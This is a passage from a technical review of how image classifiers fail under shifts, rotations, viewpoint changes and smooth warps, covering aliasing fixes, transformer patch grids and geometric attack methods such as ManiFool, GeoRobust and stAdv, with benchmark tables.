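If aliasing is the cause, removing the fast waves before sampling should help. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, put a small blur before the sampling step. A blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the filtered row above into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Keeping every second value now gives 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 for the original row and 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 for the shifted one, and both average 0.25.

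Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives the same label to two shifted copies of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the widest blur raised the consistency of a network trained without shifted pictures from 88.1% to 98.1%, removing about five-sixths of the disagreements. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet. ResNet50's consistency rose from 89.20% to 91.31%, and across nine networks the strongest blur tested removed between a tenth and a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly in all nine, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

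The two tests differ in ways that favour CIFAR-10. Zhang used circular (wrap-around) shifts on CIFAR-10 but shifted crops on ImageNet. He also left the first strided convolution unblurred in several of the ImageNet networks, including ResNet50, to save computation.

Azulay and Weiss point out that blurring makes the averages equal but not the individual values, so the next non-linear step can make the averages differ again. For example, if the next layer subtracts 0.25 from each value and applies ReLU, the original row gives 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, while the shifted row gives only zeros. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

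### Sampling that follows the shift

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, removed the fixed grid instead. A layer with a stride of 2 could keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and shifting the row by one position swaps the two sets. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the L2 norm of each set and keeps the set with the larger norm. In the unblurred example, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for the original row and the same two edges for the shifted row. An image has four such sets, one for each combination of even and odd rows and columns.

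Consistency of ResNet-18 in their tests, with the widest of their blurs:

| Test | Standard | Blurred | Adaptive | Adaptive and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, circular shifts | 80.39% | 87.88% | 100% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, circular shifts | 90.88% | 98.19% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted crops | 90.81% | 95.13% | 95.12% | 96.25% |

Adaptive sampling removes all the instability under circular shifts of whole pixels, even in an untrained network. Azulay and Weiss got the same result on CIFAR-10 by training a network without strided layers, which had about the same accuracy (80%). This is strong evidence that sampling causes all the disagreement in this artificial setting.

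About half of the disagreements remain with shifted crops, which are closer to what a moving camera does. Chaman and Dokmanić attribute the remaining disagreements to the borders, where one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. Each convolution spreads the difference further inward until it reaches the whole internal image.

Moving an image can change the label even when the object stays in view. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation*, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which every crop kept the object in view. An attacker who could choose any one-pixel shift changed the label of 10.2% of pictures for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and 2.7% for an alias-free network with a similar design. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 24.8% and 12.3%. Removing aliasing therefore also helps with realistic shifts, but the benefit shrinks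 as more new background enters the picture.

### Centred photographs

Networks usually train on random crops, so each photograph appears in many positions during training. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches networks to ignore shifts, but only in pictures like those in the training set. ImageNet photographs share what they call a photographer's bias. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. A network can fit such pictures perfectly without learning to recognize a small terrier in a corner.

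One experiment placed photographs of different sizes on a larger background. A one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time when the photograph nearly filled the frame, and about 30% of the time for the more modern networks when it was only 100 pixels wide. Another experiment scored each test picture by its similarity to its ten nearest training pictures, using a network's internal features. Shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the label for the pictures with the highest similarity, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for those with the lowest.

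The comparison by similarity has a weakness, because unusual pictures are also harder to classify, and a label that barely outscores the others will flip after almost any change. Azulay and Weiss found that low confidence predicts instability, though apparently less well than dissimilarity does. The experiment with different sizes is better evidence, because the network's answers for the same photographs become less stable at smaller sizes.

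Aliasing in the strided layers makes a network's output depend on position, and training suppresses this effect for familiar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, the consistency of a network trained on circular shifts fell from 97.84% to 84.94%, and that of a network that uses blurring fell from 98.19% to 89.21%. A network with adaptive sampling stayed at 100%, because its consistency does not depend on what it has learned.

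### Patch grids and position encodings

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, and attention layers then repeatedly update each vector with a weighted mix of all the others. Developers typically implement the cutting step as a convolution whose stride equals the patch width (*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, 2026). With 16-pixel patches, the transformer therefore applies a stride of 16 in one step, while a convolutional network builds up that stride over several layers. After a one-pixel shift, every patch covers different content. Whole patches move onto whole patches only when the shift is a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 256.

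Shifman and Weiss moved an image crop sideways pixel by pixel and plotted the probability of the correct label under DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. The probability swung up and down, which they attributed to the model splitting the image into separate patches.

Even a shift by a whole patch can change a vision transformer's output, because of position encodings. Attention alone treats the patches as an unordered collection, so the network needs extra information about where each one came from. An absolute encoding adds a vector specific to each place in the grid, so moving a patch changes the network's representation of it. Relative encodings avoid this problem because they depend only on the offset between two patches. But Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that relative encodings don't protect against shifts smaller than a patch, which change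 what the patches contain.

Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt XCiT, a transformer that forms its patches with a short series of convolutions. They filtered out fast waves before every sampling step and around the non-linear functions, and dropped the position encodings. They then let an attacker choose among all 169 circular shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction:

| ImageNet network | No attack | Worst shift |
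|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% |

Aliasing thus explains most of the damage from circular shifts in transformers too, although the changes were all made together, so it is unclear how much the position encodings contributed. With these changes, training the small network took 487 hours instead of 69. The alias-free network also did better than the others on shifted crops, though it still lost some accuracy. A plain vision transformer lost the most.

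Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on position encodings in *What DINO Saw*. They fitted a linear formula to predict each patch's position from the network's final features, using microscope images with no natural top or centre. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and around 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average position. The small version of DINOv2 scored 0.86. DINOv3 scored 0.97, although it uses a relative encoding that its developers had adjusted to keep position out of the features. In a small experiment that showed how this can happen, a single attention layer with that type of encoding learned to reproduce its patches' positions from random input.

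Vision transformers trained to classify labelled pictures scored far lower, at 0.07 for a standard one and 0.21 for DeiT. Little position information seems to reach the final features of such networks in a simple form, so the patch grid is probably the larger cause of changed labels. This is an inference, because Pawlowsky and colleagues measured features, not labels.

### Which causes also apply to rotation

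Aliasing also affects rotation. A slight rotation moves all the pixels in a small region by nearly the same amount, so each region undergoes its own small shift. Zhang tested the blurred ResNet50 on short clips in which a still picture gradually moves or turns. Blurring reduced how often the label changed between consecutive frames, from 4.86% to 3.78% for shifts and from 6.79% to 5.67% for rotations. However, the clips contain only small movements, not the 30-degree turns used in attacks.

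Rotation also changes the answer for a reason that no sampling method can remove. Shifting a convolution's input shifts its output, but rotating the input doesn't simply rotate the output. The filter in the example subtracts the pixel to the left, so it detects the edges of vertical stripes. Rotating the stripes by 90 degrees makes every pixel equal to its left neighbour, so the output is zero everywhere. The network needs other filters for the rotated stripes, and it has to learn which combinations of them still indicate the same object.

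Most training photographs show their subjects upright, so a network has little reason to learn to recognise rotated ones. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, argue that a network's preference for upright views can only come from its training data. Engstrom and colleagues' results fit this account, since rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did, and training on rotated pictures recovered much of the lost accuracy. The bias towards centred subjects matters only for shifts, because a centred object stays centred when the picture is rotated about its middle.

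Both kinds of movement cause border effects, but Engstrom and colleagues' padding experiment indicates that lost content is not the main reason rotations fool classifiers.

Whole-pixel shifts copy every value exactly, so interpolation blur can't explain why classifiers fail when a crop shifts by one pixel. It does affect fractional shifts and almost all rotations. A half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation erases a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel and weakens a wave that repeats every four pixels to 71% of its strength. None of these studies measures how much of the damage from rotation comes from this blur. Fractional shifts can change the answer even with little blur. Michaeli and Soudry made half-pixel shifts with sinc interpolation, which largely avoids the blur, and the standard XCiT-Nano was slightly less consistent than under whole-pixel shifts (82.0% against 83.7%).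 With adaptive sampling, consistency was 100% under whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% under these half-pixel shifts.

In a transformer, rotating an image changes both the content of the patches and their places in the grid. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) identifies the position encoding as the reason exact rotation symmetry is hard to build into these networks. A relative encoding that handles shifts can still fail under rotation, because two patches that were side by side may end up one above the other. An encoding based only on distance would avoid this problem, but the content of each patch would still change. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* therefore redesigns both the patch step and the attention layers to handle rotations and reflections.

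## Do larger and newer networks resist geometric attacks?

Larger versions of the same network often keep more accuracy under rotation, shift and scaling, but size alone does not reliably predict robustness. In a test of 18 ImageNet networks, a vision transformer with 88 million parameters (learned weights) kept 23% accuracy, while a convolutional network with 26 million kept 54%. Newer pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 also lose accuracy on rotated pictures and unusual views. However, most tests of these models use fixed sets of pictures and do not search for the most harmful movement.

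Researchers measure either how far a picture has to move before its label changes, or how many pictures keep the right label under the worst movement within a fixed range. The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose network A mislabels one picture after a 5-degree rotation and another only after 50 degrees, while network B mislabels them after 18 and 19. The average smallest rotation that causes an error is 27.5 degrees for A and 18.5 for B, so A looks more robust by the first measure. But if the attacker can rotate pictures by at most 15 degrees, A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%.

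### ManiFool and the smallest movement

Manitest, described earlier, searches over a grid, which becomes very slow as the number of movement parameters grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a method called ManiFool, which steps towards the decision boundary and is fast enough for ImageNet networks. For a choice between two classes, let f be a score that is positive as long as the label stays the same. ManiFool then works as follows:

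1. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the pixels.
2. Find the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that comes closest to the pixel change that would lower f fastest.
3. Choose the step length that lowers f most, and add part of the previous step, which helps the search get past small bumps.
4. Apply the resulting movement to the picture, with bilinear interpolation.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the moved picture.

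The second step uses a matrix J with one column for each movement parameter. The column lists how fast each pixel changes as that parameter grows. The direction is

$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla f(x)$$

The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for the different amounts by which a one-pixel shift and a one-degree rotation change the image. For example, suppose that a one-pixel shift changes the image by 5 in L2 and a one-degree rotation changes it by 2. If the two changes are at right angles and each lowers the score f by 1, the formula gives 1/25 of a pixel of shift for every 1/4 of a degree of rotation. ManiFool therefore mostly rotates this image, because rotation lowers the score by the same amount with less change to the image.

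When there are more than two classes, ManiFool repeats the search for each of the most probable wrong labels and keeps the shortest result. It measures length much as Manitest does, but along the direct path to the final movement instead of the shortest path.

On 1,000 MNIST pictures, with shift, rotation and scaling combined, ManiFool's average score was 1.26 and Manitest's was 1.25, but ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per picture and Manitest took 29.5. For shifts alone, ManiFool scored 1.68 and Manitest 1.54, and their times were about equal.

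ManiFool relies on gradients, which worked poorly when Engstrom and colleagues used them to search for the worst rotation and shift. It can miss a closer failure if the score has to rise before it falls, so it tends to overstate how far an image must move. On MNIST, its estimates were 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's. Kanbak and colleagues did not make this comparison on ImageNet, so the error there is unknown.

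In a test of ManiFool on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with AlexNet and several VGG and ResNet networks, deeper networks within each family needed larger movements to change the label. Across families, larger networks were not always more robust. ResNet-18 was less robust than VGG-16 despite having more layers, and VGG-16 was less robust than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters. Some movements that changed the label were too small to see, including one that made AlexNet classify a horse as a basset hound.

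Kanbak and colleagues also tried ten random movements of each chosen size on every picture. Robustness again rose with depth, but the ranking changed, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks. A test with random movements therefore can't replace a search for harmful ones, even if the goal is only to rank networks.

One extra round of training on images transformed by ManiFool raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's score from 1.13 to 1.78, while training on random movements of similar size raised it to 1.55.

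### GeoRobust and the worst movement in a range

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, start from a fixed range and look for the movement that does the most harm. Their method, GeoRobust, needs only the network's outputs. It tries to minimise the margin loss

$$\ell(\theta) = F_y(T_\theta(x)) - \max_{k \neq y} F_k(T_\theta(x))$$

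where θ lists the rotation, shift and scaling, T_θ(x) is the moved picture, and F_k is the network's score for class k. The loss is the lead of the correct class y over its closest rival, so a negative value means that the network mislabels the picture.

The search repeatedly cuts the range into thirds. Suppose the attacker may rotate a picture by up to 20 degrees either way, and the unrotated picture has a loss of 3.0. GeoRobust divides the range into three boxes about 13.3 degrees wide and tests the centres of the two new ones. If the loss is 2.0 at −13.3 degrees and 0.9 at 13.3, GeoRobust then divides the right-hand box into thirds and tests 8.9 and 17.8 degrees, where it finds losses of 1.3 and 0.7. With several parameters, each box has a side for each parameter, and GeoRobust cuts along the longest sides.

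GeoRobust chooses which boxes to divide next by balancing low losses against large unexplored areas. If the loss can't change faster than some slope K, the lowest loss a box could contain is the loss at its centre minus K times half its longest side. K is unknown, so the basic rule, taken from a 1993 optimisation method called DIRECT, selects each box that would contain the lowest possible loss for at least one value of K. In the example, that is the small box at 17.8 degrees if K is below about 0.29 per degree, and the large box at −13.3 degrees if K is higher, because a larger box leaves more room for the loss to fall. GeoRobust therefore divides both. Wang and colleagues relax the rule to admit more boxes of each size, since a graphics processor can test many pictures at once for little extra time.

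On one ResNet50, with rotation, shift and scaling combined, GeoRobust reduced accuracy to 46% using about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per image. A grid search over 100,000 settings reached the same accuracy in 251 seconds, and a random search over 8,000 settings reached 49%. GeoRobust's advantage over random search was smaller with fewer transformation parameters and disappeared for rotation alone.

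### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Wang and colleagues then tested 18 ready-made networks from TIMM, a public collection. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction (a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel picture) and scaling by up to 10%. In their results, "attack" is the accuracy left after the search, and "verified" is the share of pictures for which GeoRobust's estimated lower bound on the loss stays above zero. The networks are in order of size:

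| Network | Parameters (millions) | No attack | Attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 | 77.96% | 40.80% | 36.80% |
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.40% | 10.60% | 9.00% |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 73.60% | 28.20% | 24.20% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 24 | 75.00% | 30.60% | 27.00% |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.40% | 54.00% | 31.12% |
| Inception v4 | 43 | 78.40% | 40.20% | 36.40% |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.00% | 54.20% | 48.20% |
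| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.40% | 53.80% | 46.20% |
| Mixer | 60 | 72.20% | 27.20% | 23.40% |
| BEiT-16 | 65 | 83.80% | 56.40% | 52.00% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 69 | 81.60% | 49.40% | 40.00% |
| PiT | 74 | 79.40% | 36.60% | 20.00% |
| XCiT | 84 | 76.80% | 40.40% | 20.60% |
| ViT-16 | 86 | 81.40% | 41.20% | 34.20% |
| ViT-32 | 88 | 75.60% | 23.40% | 19.00% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.20% | 34.60% | 13.20% |
| Large BEiT-16 | 230 | 85.60% | 65.60% | 58.20% |
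| Large ViT-16 | 300 | 83.40% | 49.20% | 40.20% |

Wang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust. The rank correlation between size and accuracy under attack is about 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without the two largest networks, it drops to about 0.05. ViT-32 is over three times the size of ResNet50 but keeps less than half as much accuracy under attack.

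Size seems to help more within a family of networks. The large versions of ViT-16 and BEiT-16 keep 8 and 9 points more than the ordinary ones. Michaeli and Soudry's standard XCiT networks followed the same pattern under circular shifts. But ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 all keep about 54%, although the largest has more than twice as many parameters as the smallest.

A network's accuracy on unmoved pictures predicts its accuracy under geometric attack much better than its size does, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. This is partly because a network can't keep accuracy it never had. However, the share of accuracy that a network keeps under attack also correlates with its original accuracy, at about 0.7. Better training may improve both.

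Wang and colleagues also suggest that extra depth helps more than extra width. Wide ResNet50 keeps less accuracy than ResNet50, but the evidence for depth is mostly the jump from 10.6% for ResNet34 to 54.0% for ResNet50. These networks differ by only 4 million parameters, and adding another hundred layers to ResNet50 brought no further gain. Differences in training could explain the jump, since Wang and colleagues used ready-made networks instead of training them all under the same conditions.

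The type of network and its training seem to matter more than its size. ViT-16 and ViT-32 are almost equally large, but ViT-16, which uses patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32, keeps 18 points more, as one would expect if the patch grid causes part of the damage. BEiT-16, a transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, keeps 15 points more than ViT-16. Wang and colleagues think this training may teach it more about geometry. Newer designs aren't always more robust. Swin, XCiT and PiT all do worse than ResNet50, which is several years older.

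Nearly all the figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each network was tested on about 500 pictures. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, including the 2.4-point gain from adversarial training in Inception v3.

### Why "verified" is not a proof

The true worst-case accuracy should lie between the "attack" and "verified" figures. Since the search can miss a harmful movement between the tested points, GeoRobust also estimates how low the loss could go:

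$$\ell^*_{\min} = \ell(c_o) - \hat{K}_{\max}\,\bar\sigma_o$$

Here c_o is the centre of the box with the lowest loss found so far, K̂_max is the steepest slope measured between tested points, and σ̄_o is half the sum of the box's side lengths.

In the rotation example, the steepest slope after the first division is (3.0 − 0.9)/13.3, or about 0.16 per degree. The best box reaches 6.7 degrees to either side of its centre, so the estimate is 0.9 − 1.05 = −0.15. The attack has failed, but GeoRobust doesn't count the picture as verified. After the second division, the best box reaches only 2.2 degrees to either side, and the estimate rises to 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, so GeoRobust now counts the picture as verified.

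The estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the loss falls to −1 in a narrow dip at −5 degrees, which all five tested angles miss. The slope into the dip is much steeper than 0.16 per degree, so the true minimum is below the supposed lower bound of 0.35. Such dips are plausible, since Engstrom and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 pictures fail at only a small number of grid settings. A proof would need a maximum slope that holds across the whole range, and would have to apply it to every box. GeoRobust uses the steepest slope seen so far and applies it only to the current best box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on having found the box that contains the true minimum. In their ResNet50 test, the estimate kept changing after the search had settled, because GeoRobust kept finding steeper slopes.

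Their proof of convergence is sound if the network's output has a maximum slope, but it promises little for a short search. After T divisions with n parameters, the lowest loss found exceeds the true minimum by less than

$$\tilde{K}\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

where K̃ is the true maximum slope after rescaling the range of each parameter to length 1. The benchmark used up to 150 rounds and four parameters, so the guaranteed gap is about 0.29K̃, and K̃ is unknown. Making the guarantee ten times tighter would take about 10,000 times as many rounds.

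In practice, the estimates are often good. For single movements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the verified accuracy matched a fine grid search exactly. In the benchmark, the gap between the two columns is under 10 points for 14 of the 18 networks and 17 to 23 points for the other four (PiT, XCiT, Swin and ResNet50). Steep slopes lower the estimate, which may explain the gaps for PiT, XCiT and Swin. ResNet50's search averaged only 805 queries, while every other network's averaged at least 1,278, so its 54% might fall with a longer search.

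In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) applied GeoRobust to a program that estimates an aircraft's position from photographs of a runway. GeoRobust found more harmful camera rotations than random search did, and gradient search was again no better than random. They also report that GeoRobust rules out over 80% of the range within ten rounds, but this overstates what the method shows. A box left undivided in one round is only less promising than the others, and the convergence proof relies on eventually dividing every box. Theau and Ducoffe leave formal verification to later work.

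### CLIP, DINOv2 and other pretrained models

OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures without labels. Both models turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which a separate step can turn into a label. Many studies of these models measure how much the features change when the picture moves, usually by the cosine similarity between the lists before and after, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

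Similar features don't guarantee the same label. Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of the first of two features. Changing the features from (0.1, 3) to (−0.1, 3) reverses the label, although the cosine similarity is 0.998. Changing them from (1, 3) to (1, −3) doesn't change the label, although the similarity is −0.8.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated pictures of printed and handwritten characters and compared each network's features before and after the rotation. The features of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed highly similar up to about 30 degrees and were less similar at larger angles. DINOv2's features changed most, while those of SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed less.

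Qiu and colleagues then tested whether complete vision-language models could tell when one picture was a rotated copy of another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's features were fairly stable, but it identified only 2% of the rotated copies of handwritten characters. GPT-5.2 identified 70% of them, and 99% of the rotated photographs. This task tests reasoning about pairs of pictures, so a model could fail it and yet label each picture correctly.

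Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far the features of four CLIP and two DINOv2 models spread under nine common edits, at five strengths each. Only one edit, an elastic distortion, clearly moves image content. Features spread less in CLIP's transformers than in its ResNets of similar size under all nine edits. In GeoRobust's test, by contrast, ResNet50 kept more accuracy than either ordinary ViT. The two results are compatible because the networks had different training and Liu and colleagues did not search for the worst edit. They also found that average classification accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the features spread further apart. Feature measurements can therefore help predict average accuracy, but average accuracy gives little information about what an attacker could achieve.

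Pawlowsky and colleagues tested how well DINOv2's features identify the object at each point of a picture. The overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 for ordinary pictures, 0.760 after a circular shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without position encodings scored only 0.436 after a quarter turn, so these encodings can't be the main reason for the drop. All the movements were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could choose the angle might do more damage.

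Most of the worst-case evidence on newer designs comes from classifiers trained on labelled images, such as the ConvNeXt-T network that Shifman and Weiss tested. None of the three studies of pretrained models searched for the worst rotation or shift, so their results can't be compared directly with GeoRobust's.

### Changing the viewpoint

Photographing an object from a new position can reveal sides that no rotation or warp of the original photograph can reproduce. Datasets such as ObjectNet include unusual viewpoints, but as *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out, they don't measure the worst case. To find the worst viewpoint, an attacker needs a way to produce a picture of the object from any chosen position.

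ViewFool, an attack from 2022, does this with a neural radiance field, a small network trained on photographs of one object from many sides. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density. A program then computes each pixel of a new view by adding up the colours along a line from the camera, giving less weight to points hidden behind dense material. The attacker can vary six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its angle, each within a fixed range.

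ViewFool searches for a region of harmful viewpoints, described by a bell-shaped distribution over the six numbers. It raises the average loss over that region and adds a term that keeps the region from shrinking to a single point. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that a ResNet-50 can have several separate regions of harmful viewpoints for the same object, similar to the separate peaks that Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation and shift. Their attack, GMVFool, therefore uses several bell-shaped distributions at once. It is also 160 times faster than ViewFool, partly because it builds the radiance field more quickly.

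Ruan and colleagues used GMVFool to make ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 pictures taken from viewpoints that mislead classifiers. They report that CLIP and BLIP, another model trained on pictures and text, also do poorly on these pictures. They did not search for new viewpoints against each model, so CLIP and BLIP could do even worse on viewpoints chosen to mislead them.

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared nine pretrained models without searching for harmful views. They called a view unstable if a model's features changed a lot between it and neighbouring views. They divided unstable views into accidental views, which hide an object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly from the side, and other unusual views that were probably rare in training. They measured classification accuracy separately, by training a single layer to predict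 the object's class from each model's features.

Accuracy on CO3D, a set of real objects filmed from all around, for five of the nine models:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 878 | 99.85% | 99.10% | 81.21% |
| ConvNeXt | 847 | 99.74% | 96.51% | 87.34% |
| MAE | 631 | 93.97% | 90.26% | 66.49% |
| DINOv2 | 89 | 98.94% | 84.01% | 77.49% |
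| DeiT III | 87 | 96.08% | 74.57% | 73.45% |

Larger models did better on unusual views. On both CO3D and a set of computer-generated household objects, all four models listed with more than 200 million parameters beat all four listed with fewer than 90 million. The models also differed in design and training data, so size may not be the cause. On accidental views, size was a poor predictor of performance. For example, MAE did worse than DINOv2 despite being seven times as large. An error on an accidental view is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model, because a person might not recognise the object either.

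CLIP did worse without the extra layer, when Michalkiewicz and colleagues picked the class name whose text features were closest to the image's features. On the household objects, the correct class was among CLIP's top five predictions for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental views.

Each model was tested on its own unstable views, so the comparison between models is rough. The models' sets of accidental views had an average overlap of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical sets, but the overlap for unusual views was only 0.12. A set of difficult views chosen with one model may therefore miss most of the views that are difficult for another.

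## How do smooth local warps fool a classifier?

A smooth local warp fools a classifier mainly by moving the edges in a picture by a fraction of a pixel. Brightness changes sharply across an edge, so even a tiny movement can change the pixel values there by more than a usual pixel budget allows, while the shapes look almost the same to a person. Rotating and shifting a picture gives an attacker only three numbers to choose, while a flow field for a CIFAR-10 picture gives 2,048, a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each of the 1,024 pixels. In 99.56% of attempts, an attack called stAdv used this freedom to make a CIFAR-10 network give a label chosen in advance.

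### How stAdv finds a warp

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, which warps an image with a flow field. For each pixel i of the new image, the field gives a displacement (Δu_i, Δv_i) to the point in the original from which the pixel takes its value. That point usually lies between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation, which also provides the gradients for finding a flow field that fools the classifier.

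stAdv looks for the flow field that minimises L_adv + λL_flow. The first term pushes the network towards the target label t:

$$L_{adv} = \max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} z_j - z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

Here z denotes the logits for the warped picture, so the loss is the highest logit minus the target's logit. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is ship, the loss is 2. It falls to 0 once ship has the highest logit. Xiao and colleagues took this loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

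The other term penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{flow} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

where N(p) are the neighbours of pixel p. Two neighbours that both move half a pixel to the right add nothing. If one moves half a pixel to the right and the other half a pixel to the left, their displacements differ by 1. The penalty therefore limits bending, not movement. Shifting the whole picture by five pixels costs nothing, while a 30-degree rotation is expensive because the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by about half a pixel everywhere.

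The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments and minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser. L-BFGS uses the changes between recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves, so it can take better steps than plain gradient descent. If a step doesn't lower the objective enough, the optimiser shortens it and tries again.

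The 99.56% success rate was on a ResNet32 with 0.47 million parameters. On a wide ResNet34 with 46 million, the rate was 98.84%, and on three MNIST networks it was at least 99.95%. These rates are a poor measure of which network is more robust, because stAdv has no fixed limit on the size of the warp and can distort an image further when a smaller warp fails.

Gradient search works well for smooth local warps, although it did no better than random guessing for rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that it failed there because it had only three numbers to vary.

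### Why edges matter most

For a small displacement d_i, the change in a pixel's value is roughly the picture's own gradient at that point times the displacement:

$$x'_i - x_i \approx \nabla x_i \cdot d_i$$

The gradient ∇x_i gives how fast the brightness changes across and down the picture. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the boundary between a dark object and a bright background, with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. If every pixel takes its value from a point 0.1 pixels further right, only the third one changes. It becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, an increase of 0.06, or about 15/255, which is nearly twice the usual limit of 8/255.

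In a sky that brightens by 2/255 from one pixel to the next, moving the content by 0.1 pixels changes each value by only 0.2/255. To change a value by 8/255, the attacker has to move the sky by 4 pixels, but a sharp edge by only about 0.05. Direction also matters, because moving content along a straight edge leaves the pixel values unchanged.

The effect on the loss follows from the chain rule:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,(\nabla x_i\cdot d_i)$$

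Displacing a pixel affects the loss only where the loss is sensitive to the pixel's value and nearby pixels have different values. Many small contributions add up, as they do in a pixel-norm attack. In the earlier example of a linear score, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 raised the score by 0.96. Suppose 1,000 of those values lie beside edges like the one above, with the same average weight of 0.01. Moving each by 0.1 pixels in its most harmful direction changes its value by 0.06, which raises the score by 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.6. A real warp raises it by less, because the three colour values of a pixel move together and the smoothness penalty discourages neighbouring pixels from moving in different directions.

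Xiao and colleagues' pictures of the flow fields match this calculation. On MNIST, the displacements are concentrated along the outline of the digit. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow falls on the bike, even though the picture contains other objects. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that edges are important for misleading classifiers, but it is weak evidence about which features the network uses. A gradient-based warp will concentrate on edges almost regardless of what the network has learned, because displacements elsewhere barely change the pixel values.

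Aliasing may also contribute, because a smooth warp acts on each small region almost like a shift by a fraction of a pixel. None of the studies of warps measures this effect.

### ADef and the size of the warp

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, looked for a small warp that produces any wrong label. Their method adapts DeepFool's repeated steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Let s be the correct class's lead over a rival, and let G_i be the rate at which the rival gains on it as pixel i moves. By the chain rule, G_i is the gradient of the rival's relative score multiplied by the picture's gradient at that pixel. The smallest flow field that should close the gap, measured by the sum of its squared displacements, is

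$$d_i = \frac{s}{\sum_j |G_j|^2}\,G_i$$

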